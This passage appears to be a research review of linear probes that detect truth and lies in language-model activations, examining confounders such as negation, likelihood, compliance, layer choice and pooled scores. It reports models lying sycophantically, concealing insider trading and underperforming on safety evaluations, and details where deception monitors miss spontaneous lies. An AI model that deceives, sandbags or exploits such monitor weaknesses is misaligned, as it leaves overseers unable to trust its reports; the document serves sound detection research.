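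In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that probes detect more than likelihood. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or married a particular person. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with wrong ones and calculated, for each scoring method, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

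A linear probe beat all the likelihood scores, by an average of 40% in relative terms. One of these scores was the probability that the model would answer "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, so the comparison covers a kind of likelihood that the check by Marks and Tegmark did not. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model's probability of producing such an answer is almost certainly below 1%, so a probe that tracked only this probability should not have ranked it first.

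This result also calls for caution because the probe's lead varied from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. The probe had learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the likelihood scores involved no training, so some of its lead could come from learning what correct answers in this dataset look like. One way to check would be to insert a wrong answer that the model never produced and count how often the probe ranks it first.

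Probes on activations can have only a small advantage over other predictors trained on labelled examples. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of .81 for a probe that predicts whether a chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer, and .77 to .78 for a baseline that uses only the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when the test pooled different questions. They could still separate two answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

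### A single axis and a full probe

Even a probe that does detect truth may not have found a single truth direction. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis in this study is the direction that captures as much as possible of the differences between paired activations. On held-out pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it had a lower AUROC than an ordinary linear probe:

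| Statements | Single axis | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | .938 | .989 | .051 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | .792 | .854 | .062 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | .638 | .841 | .203 |

These scores come from the best layer, and choosing the best layer would give an AUROC above .5 even if the labels meant nothing. Vicidomini therefore randomly swapped the labels within pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, 200 times. For the common facts, the AUROC averaged .588, which is the chance level here, and none of the repetitions came near the actual score of .938.

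Vicidomini interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes up more than one dimension, especially when the facts are obscure or varied. But a linear probe also uses a single direction, w, so a gap between two directions doesn't by itself show that truth needs several directions. In the imaginary model with statements about Paris and copper, the axis would match the difference in means, and only the topic would make its AUROC lower than that of the probe, (1, −1).

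A similar problem affects a result in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). The paper trained one truthfulness probe, then a second that had to be perpendicular to the first. The second probe still did better than chance, and the paper concluded that truth lies in a subspace of several dimensions. In the imaginary model, the direction perpendicular to the probe is (1, 1). It gives the true statements scores of 9 and 1 and the false ones 7 and −1, for an AUROC of .75, even though truth has only one dimension there. Stronger evidence for several dimensions would be that the change from false to true points in different directions for different kinds of statement.

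The gap between a linear probe and a difference in means can also nearly disappear for reasons unrelated to truth. Armstrong and colleagues found that the two methods differed by at most 2.1 percentage points when both used the same 50 questions. This may be because 50 questions are too few for the probe to learn which other variations to cancel.

In Vicidomini's experiments, removing the full stop at the end of each sentence reduced the average gap across six models from .094 to .016. Without the full stop, the last token is no longer the same in both sentences of a pair. It is the answer, such as "star" or "planet", so its activation also reflects which word it is. The average AUROC was then .534 even before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined the words of the sentence and the activation cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. Truth had seemed more one-dimensional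 partly because the measurement also captured which word the answer was. Yu and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues both read activations at the last token of the answer, so their probes could have the same problem.

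## Evidence from testing truth probes on new kinds of statement

If a model represents truth along a single direction, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about animals, on negated statements and on answers to questions. Such transfer is the closest counterpart to the constant offsets in the word analogy claim, because the step from false to true should be the same regardless of a statement's topic or wording.

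Transfer to new kinds of statement is better evidence than accuracy on one dataset, because a confounder can produce transfer only if it correlates with truth in both sets of statements. This can still happen, for instance when the same language model wrote the false statements in both sets. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares each probe's score with a floor, the best score achievable from simple features of the input. In four well-known probing studies, a floor computed from the text alone explained much of some results, while other results held up.

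### Probes that fail on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA-30B. Using last-layer activations, classifiers trained on other topics were right about 82.6% of statements about scientific facts. On negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, and it was 37.3% in two earlier layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so random guessing would have done better.

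A score below chance suggests that the classifiers had learned something that adding "not" to a sentence doesn't change. For example, "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together in both versions of the sentence, so a classifier that detected this would label both as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53 to 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. Better data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled.

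They also applied Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels, to pairs of statements and their negations. In two of the three layers, the probe gave the statements without a negation an average score of at least .968 and the negated ones at most .035. These scores are opposite and confident, as the method requires, but the probe had only learned to detect the negation. Its accuracy never exceeded 57%.

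### A second direction that depends on "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negation with two directions. Along the general direction, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other. Along the second direction, the sides depend on polarity, which is whether the statement contains a negation. A small example with two numbers per activation shows the effect:

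| Statement | Activation | Score on (1, 2), learned from affirmative statements | Score on the general direction, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference in means between the two affirmative statements is a multiple of (1, 2), which puts the negated statements in the wrong order. When the training data include all four statements, the second number averages to zero, leaving the general direction.

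The reversal happens only because the second number is larger than the first. If the second number were 0.5 instead of 2, the affirmative statements would give the direction (1, 0.5), and the negated statements would score 0.75 and −0.75 along it, in the right order. So whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends on which of the two directions is stronger in the activations.

Vicidomini found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of .981 on new affirmative facts and .079 on negated ones. A general direction computed from both kinds of statement scored .954 on the negated facts.

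Bürger and colleagues report the two-dimensional pattern in several model families. Their detector, which uses the general direction, identified simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic ones with 82%. But the general direction might be a mixture of narrower features. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that the experiments can't rule this out, but pointed out that the direction had worked on new topics and new types of statement.

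### Which models pass, and at which layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure on negation lies in the models, not the probes. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
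| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and in these models the type of probe made little difference. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above .5 as success, so a probe could pass on a topic while being nearly useless as a detector. They also trained new probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had AUROCs of .50 to .58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The direction therefore comes from what the model learned, although that could equally be a confounder.

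The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, and they transferred well only from the middle layers onwards.

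The two directions described by Bürger and colleagues explain this change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more. The two-dimensional pattern therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues probed this model at layers 12 and 13, where the two directions are close to equally strong, so its result of 4 out of 6 might improve a few layers later.

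### The choice of layer as a scoring choice

A researcher can report that a truth direction fails completely on negated statements or handles them well, depending on which layer of the model they choose. Word analogy tests had a similar problem, since a solver could answer "nurse" or "gynecologist" depending on its settings. If the researcher chooses the layer that scores best on the negated statements, those statements are no longer an independent test, because their labels helped select the direction.

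Vicidomini's test with shuffled labels showed that choosing the best layer inflates the score even when the directions are meaningless. The test used 45 true and 45 false statements, so the AUROC of a meaningless direction has a standard deviation of about .06. If 29 layers gave independent results, the best of them would average about .62. Vicidomini's average was lower, at .588, probably because neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore give correlated results. But 5% of the runs exceeded .664.

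More data reduce this effect, but with 300 statements of each kind, the best of 29 independent layers would still average an AUROC of about .55. That hardly affects an AUROC of .99, but it is enough to pass a threshold of .5. Choosing the best of several probes also inflates results. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten classifiers for each dataset and layer, so their 82.6% is probably a little too high.

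Bao and colleagues instead chose layers by the distance between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group, which avoids choosing them by the transfer result itself. But Poulis and colleagues found that this measure peaks at different layers for different tasks, so it may select a poor layer for some of them. They showed results at every layer, which lets readers see how much the findings depend on the choice of layer.

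### Statements that the model has to work out

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. Some were true only if exactly two of the five cities in a list were in a given country. Others were arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". A probe trained on simple statements about cities transferred well to negations and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but poorly to the statements that required counting cities in a list.

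Training on a shorter counting task did not help. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of .57 on lists of five, where guessing would score .50 and a probe trained on lists of five scored .82. The model may handle lists of two without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. Performance fell once lists had three cities, even for probes trained on lists of three.

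A low score on such tasks can mean that the model represents truth in a different direction, or that it has not computed whether the statement is true. Garg shows why the difference matters, using a small model trained to combine the results of imaginary studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from .64 to .40, but the best score the data allowed also fell. The probe achieved 78% of the possible improvement over the floor before the change and 82% after it.

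The AUROC of .82 for lists of five cities shows that the activations contain a good deal of information that the transferred probe missed. Even a probe trained on sums with three operations did poorly on them, so there may have been little information to transfer. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions correctly. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the results.

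The prompt matters too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost perpendicular to those found without it. Even so, the prompt sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to factual statements without the prompt, but reached an average AUROC of .96 with it.

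In control tests, ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference, and a nonsense opening, "Green table running bright", did not improve transfer. Leaving out "Answer" brought the directions back close to those found without a prompt. The word may matter because the model is about to reply after "Answer:", so a probe at that token could detect the coming "yes" or "no". This would be another form of the likelihood problem from the previous section.

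### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely in Llama-3.3-70B. They covered five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
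| Ethical | A correct judgement of whether an action is wrong |

Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of .99 on empirical facts. This is good evidence for shared structure, but the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the five sets and used similar methods to make statements false, so the sets may share cues in their wording. The ethical statements came from an older dataset, so shared cues are a less likely explanation for their transfer. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and type of probe that gave the best average transfer among these five kinds, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

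The same probes had AUROCs of only about .55 on two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted the model's response as a lie if it abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest cases, the user preferred the model's original answer. A probe trained on these cases can therefore succeed by detecting that the user prefers an answer the model wouldn't have chosen, without detecting lying.

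The second kind, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, came from asking the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expected falsehoods, so true statements counted as lies. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for doing what the user expects should have one near 1. The actual score was near neither 0 nor 1. A probe trained on these cases scored about .28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

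Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five ordinary kinds had an AUROC of .74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to .62 for Llama-70B and .59 for Llama-8B. In two Qwen models, the probe directions also moved apart, but only when the researchers trained the probes with stronger limits on the size of their weights.

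### Why an adjusted cosine predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probe directions was a poor guide to transfer. It was near 0 for most pairs of datasets, including some between which probes transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore used an adjusted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

adjusted cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula emphasizes directions in which the activations vary a lot.

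Suppose activations have two components, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both probes rank activations almost entirely by the first component, because the second hardly varies. Yet their ordinary cosine is −0.8, as if they were nearly opposite. With variances of 100 and 0.01, the adjusted cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or 0.998. In Llama-3.3-70B, most of the variation lay in fewer than about 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Differences between probes in the remaining dimensions barely affect their scores but can largely determine the ordinary cosine.

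Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly to be expected, because the adjusted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements: the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and separates true from false statements there almost perfectly, so the other probe will also do well if its scores correlate strongly with the first probe's, and will do little better than guessing if they are uncorrelated.

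The adjusted cosine thus can't predict whether a probe will transfer to an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires labelled examples of that lie. It does show that nearly perpendicular probes can measure much the same thing, which weakens one argument against a general truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied probes that classify answers as right or wrong. Low ordinary cosines between such probes are weak evidence that tasks have separate truth directions. But Azizian and colleagues also report that combining probes and tasks did not overcome the failure to transfer, a result that the choice of cosine can't explain.

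### One general direction or several

When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, it did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. They take this to confirm that general truth directions exist and that training on a single dataset fails to find them.

However, a joint probe can succeed even if the datasets share no truth direction. Suppose false statements about science are at (−1, 0) and true ones at (1, 0), while false statements about ethics are at (0, −1) and true ones at (0, 1). A probe trained only on science uses the first coordinate, which is 0 for every statement about ethics, so it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. A probe trained on both can use the direction (1, 1), which classifies every statement correctly. This direction exists in the activations, but it is only the sum of the separate directions for science and ethics, and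 it wouldn't help classify a third kind of statement whose truth was represented by a third coordinate.

Testing the probe on a kind of statement left out of its training would distinguish a shared direction from such a sum. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closer to this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 25% on new tasks when the probe was trained on one dataset, but training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. However, probes trained on four kinds of truth together still did poorly on sycophantic lies.

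Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments are better evidence for several directions. In one, they removed the part of the activations that predicts one kind of truth and trained new probes on the rest. Probes for the other kinds were still almost perfect on their own data, though they should have failed if all kinds of truth shared a single direction. These probes transferred to some kinds of statement but not others. In a model the researchers fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six datasets had most importance.

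They also looked for the most general and the most specific directions. First they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction and repeated this, which gave five perpendicular directions that each worked across the datasets. After removing these and some less general ones, they found directions that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on most others. As the example with Paris and copper showed, a second perpendicular direction can do better than chance even when truth has only one dimension, so the number of directions found this way isn't a count of separate truth features.

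In another experiment on Llama-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, by 0.05 on average on a log-probability scale. Steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The test favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data like the test questions, while the data for the general one also included sycophancy. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) likewise reports that several directions each help a model tell simple true propositions from false ones.

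The evidence for a shared truth direction is strongest for short factual statements in the middle and later layers of capable models, where the same probe can work on new topics and negated statements. It is much weaker for sycophancy, answers that require several steps, and longer texts. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end with a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones. A probe that works on simple facts therefore needs a separate test on each kind of lie it is meant to detect.

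## Evidence from lie and deception detectors

A lie detector for language models has to recognise falsehoods that the model itself produces, whatever the length of the reply or the reason for the lie. Some linear probes do this with AUROCs above .9, but in many of the tests, lies also differ from honest answers in the instruction behind them, their likelihood, or how well they follow the prompt. When researchers reverse these differences, most early probes fail, but a linear probe trained on better data still works.

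### A probe trained on two instructions

Several later studies test the detectors that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the training data for the main detector paired simple facts with instructions to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. A linear probe was trained to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. The probe's input excluded the last five tokens of each statement, so it might include "The blue whale is the…" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that followed. This prevented the probe from succeeding by detecting whether the statement was true.

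The AUROCs above .96 mentioned earlier came from tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probe's training data contained nothing similar, so this transfer is much better evidence than accuracy on more facts would be. But the training labels record only which instruction preceded the text, so it is unclear whether the probe learned to detect an intention to deceive or something that accompanies talk of deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged this problem.

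They also made two other probes. They trained one on role-play in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. They built the other from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by subtracting the activation for the answer "No" from the activation for "Yes".

### When the prompt gives away the label

In the first version of the role-play data from von Klinski and colleagues, the instruction to be an assistant or a persona revealed whether the answer was true, which is the flaw described earlier. A detector that reads only the instruction therefore has an AUROC of 1. It is a trivial baseline, like the analogy solver that ignores the offset. Probing only the answer doesn't remove the problem, because the activations of its tokens can include information from the instruction.

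The researchers wrote instructions for 15 personas, including flat-earthers, medieval physicians and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona, which gave 8,916 responses. A response counted as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave as an assistant.

In the corrected version, both answers follow the persona instruction, so a detector scores .5 if it reads only the instruction. In Llama-3.3-70B, Goldowsky-Dill's instruction probe fell from .862 to .438. Another probe reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", and its score fell from .901 to .328. A probe trained on DolusChat, a large collection of chatbot replies, hardly changed (.906 to .901). Each prompt in DolusChat has both a truthful and a deceptive reply, so its prompts don't predict the labels.

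A probe that had relied only on the instruction would have fallen to .5, not .328. The lower score suggests that it also responds to something that the shared prompt reverses, such as compliance. A truthful answer complies with the assistant instruction but not with the flat-earther one. Imagine a probe that adds 1 for a true answer and 2 for a compliant one, and subtracts the same amounts for false and non-compliant answers:

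| Instruction | Answer | Truth | Compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | True | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Assistant | False | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Flat-earther | True | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Flat-earther | False | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The first version of the test compares an assistant's true answer, which scores 3, with a flat-earther's false answer, which scores 1, so the probe ranks them correctly. When both answers follow the flat-earther instruction, the true answer scores −1 and the false answer scores 1, so the ranking reverses. When both follow the assistant instruction, the true answer scores 3 and the false answer scores −3.

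The "Did you lie?" probe showed this pattern. Its AUROC was .901 with separate instructions, .328 with the shared persona and .991 when both answers followed the assistant instruction. The last test included answers the model would not have given under that instruction, so their unfamiliarity doesn't explain the probe's failure with the shared persona.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

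To find out which properties the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues made three more datasets. In each, true answers lack a property that they usually have:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game in which false answers earn a point. After several rounds, the false answer is more likely than the true one in every test pair.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes someone called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
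- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Scores below .5 mean that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than correct ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
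|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | .862 | .438 | .399 | .747 | .170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | .941 | .819 | .720 | .640 | .393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | .196 | .655 | .643 | .000 | .956 |
| "Did you lie?" | .901 | .328 | 1.000 | .993 | .141 |
| DolusChat | .906 | .901 | .639 | 1.000 | .032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | .899 | .885 | 1.000 | .791 | .105 |
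| New probe | .980 | .976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and each failed at least one of the three tests in this model. The probes did worst on compliance, where only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored above .5. That probe ranked the answers in the other two persona columns inconsistently and ranked those about Nora completely in reverse.

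The probes may still contain information about truth despite these low scores. The imaginary probe responds to truth, but it responds more strongly to compliance. The tests measure which property affects a probe's output more when truth and another property conflict, and this is harder to pass than a test where the two are unrelated.

Results also varied between models. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least .990 on all three tests but only .171 with the shared persona. Some other confounder must therefore affect this probe, so passing the three tests isn't enough to show that a probe detects lies.

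The new probe in the last row is also linear. It was trained on simple affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on "forced-opposite" questions. In one, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled honest, although it disobeys the instruction and the model gives it a probability below 1%. A direction that tracks compliance or likelihood would misclassify these examples, so training moves the probe away from it.

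The probe's success on those two tests is unsurprising, since the training data reverse compliance and likelihood. Its result with the shared personas is more informative, because its training included no personas. It scored .976 in Llama, .900 in Gemma 3 27B and .988 in Gemma 4. It did worst on fictional personas, and its lowest score was .693, in Gemma 3 with a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

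Part of the improvement came from where the probe reads the activations. An earlier version, trained on the same kind of facts without chat formatting, scored .607 with the shared personas when it read the last token of the statement. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn raised this to .898. The compliance score was still only .164, and the researchers needed the forced-opposite questions to correct that. Someone who had tested only the last token of the statement might have concluded that simple facts can't train a useful lie detector.

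This is good evidence that the direction keeps its meaning when the model plays a role, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. The researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly as an assistant, so the true answer is always the one it would normally give. The direction could follow that usual answer, much as the probes in the answer-mass experiments followed likelihood. Following the usual answer may be exactly what a detector of knowing falsehoods should do.

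### Harmless falsehoods

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes, also in Llama-3.3-70B, on text that contains falsehoods but isn't meant to fool anyone. In one task, the model played "wrong answers only" and described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. In another, it played an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week".

Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, gave wrong answers as a game or recited a line. They flagged fewer than 36% when it translated or paraphrased a deceptive statement. Translations keep the deceptive content, so that content alone doesn't explain the false alarms. The probes may respond more to the model speaking as a character than to the text it handles.

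Two detectors for the same concept in the same model can give opposite results on almost every response. Among responses given in the role of a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

A higher threshold might have reduced false alarms. The test also used whole responses, while the instruction probe was trained on unfinished statements. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions, but a monitor that flagged most sarcasm would be hard to use.

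Researchers also disagree about what the detectors should detect. Gupta and colleagues label the medieval peasant honest, because the character's limited knowledge explains the false statements. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statements as lies, because they could mislead a user whatever the reason for them. A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would pass the second test and fail much of the first, while a perfect detector of deceptive intent would do the opposite. "Deception direction" can mean either, so researchers who claim to have found one need to specify which they mean.

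### One detector for many kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues repeated Goldowsky-Dill's method in a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and varied the instructions. Some pairs of instructions targeted particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | .689 | |
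| Best single probe for all datasets | .721 | .032 |
| Best probe for each dataset | .797 | .108 |

The .108 gain overstates what a developer could expect, because the researchers chose each matched probe after seeing its score on the dataset. To check how much of the gain was luck, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. The same probe came first on both halves in 45% of the trials, compared with about 6% by chance, so a large part of the difference between probes is real.

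They also wrote a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, so they could match a probe to each kind in advance. The matched probe beat the original one in 12 cases and ranked among the best three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Matching helps, but a probe made for "bluffing" doesn't detect bluffing specifically. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave highly correlated scores (r = .84 to .97), so the 16 kinds of deception don't each have a separate direction.

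The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The original probe scored .374, worse than guessing, and the best matched probe scored .697. In one example, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson and asks about faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would be another case of the compliance confounder.

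Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect intent, not content. But the same facts appear after both instructions, so they can't help a probe tell the instructions apart. The instructions would probably matter most even if the probes had learned to recognise only their wording or tone.

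When the researchers trained probes on part of each test dataset, the AUROC was at least .993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore separate lies from honest answers within a dataset, but it is difficult to find one that also works on other datasets.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found still larger differences between kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUROCs of their linear probe at two depths:

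| Kind of lie | A fifth of the way through the model | Two thirds of the way |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | .76 | .84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | .40 | .56 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | .64 | .31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | .14 | .13 |

For wrong answers on hazardous topics, the probe seems either to work moderately well or to point the wrong way, depending on the layer. The scores in the last row may be very low because the lie there resembles good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A probe that associates lying with misconduct would reverse the labels. More complicated probes didn't solve the problem; one that also used products of pairs of components averaged .42 over all eight results, compared with .47 for the linear probe.

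### Pooled scores

An AUROC calculated over several kinds of deception depends on how many examples there are of each. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of .94 for Llama-3.1-8B and .98 for Llama-3.3-70B with detectors trained on DolusChat. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses in the test were spontaneous for the smaller model, and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one. The rest came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive.

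The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the scores for the two kinds of deception, if both are compared with the same honest responses:

pooled AUROC = (1 − s) × AUROC for instructed lies + s × AUROC for spontaneous lies

Here s is the share of lies that are spontaneous, about 9% in the smaller model and 4% in the larger. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed on spontaneous ones would score about .95 on the smaller model and .98 on the larger. The actual scores are therefore about what we would expect from detectors that cannot detect spontaneous deception.

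The detectors separated instructed lies from honest responses to the same scenarios with an AUROC of .90 to 1.00. For spontaneous lies, the AUROC was .53 to .72, depending on the model and on whether the detector was trained on the model's own responses. At the threshold used in practice, the detectors caught 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

The failure may be less serious than it looks from these numbers, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, misleading by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis. One response labelled deceptive disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the honest response, and the detector gave the two almost identical scores. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the label or the detector was wrong.

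Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose a test has equal numbers of responses to two prompts, and 90% of the responses to the first prompt are lies, compared with 10% for the second. A detector that scores every response to the first prompt 1 and every response to the second 0 has an AUROC of .5 within each prompt, no better than chance. But its pooled AUROC is .90, because most lies come from the first prompt and most honest responses come from the second.

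*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a milder effect of this kind. For one monitoring score in a Qwen model, the AUROC rose from .732 to .793 when the test also included responses to prompts that asked for falsehoods. In the earlier example with statements about Paris and copper, pooling made a good direction look worse. Because pooling can make a detector look better or worse than it is, separate scores for each prompt and each kind of lie are more informative.

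A probe can have a high AUROC for a single kind of deception and still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of .979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when flags were limited to 1% of those turns.

### What broader training data can achieve

The most favourable results come from training on much larger and more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. They defined a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false, which avoids the question of intent. In the training data, the falsehood almost always contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking.

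Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The answer "Yes" is true after an honest reply and false after a deceptive one, and the data include both "Yes" and "No" after both kinds of reply. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning that one of these words is usually a lie. In later tests, the researchers often subtract the score for "No" from the score for "Yes", which cancels anything about the conversation that affects both scores equally.

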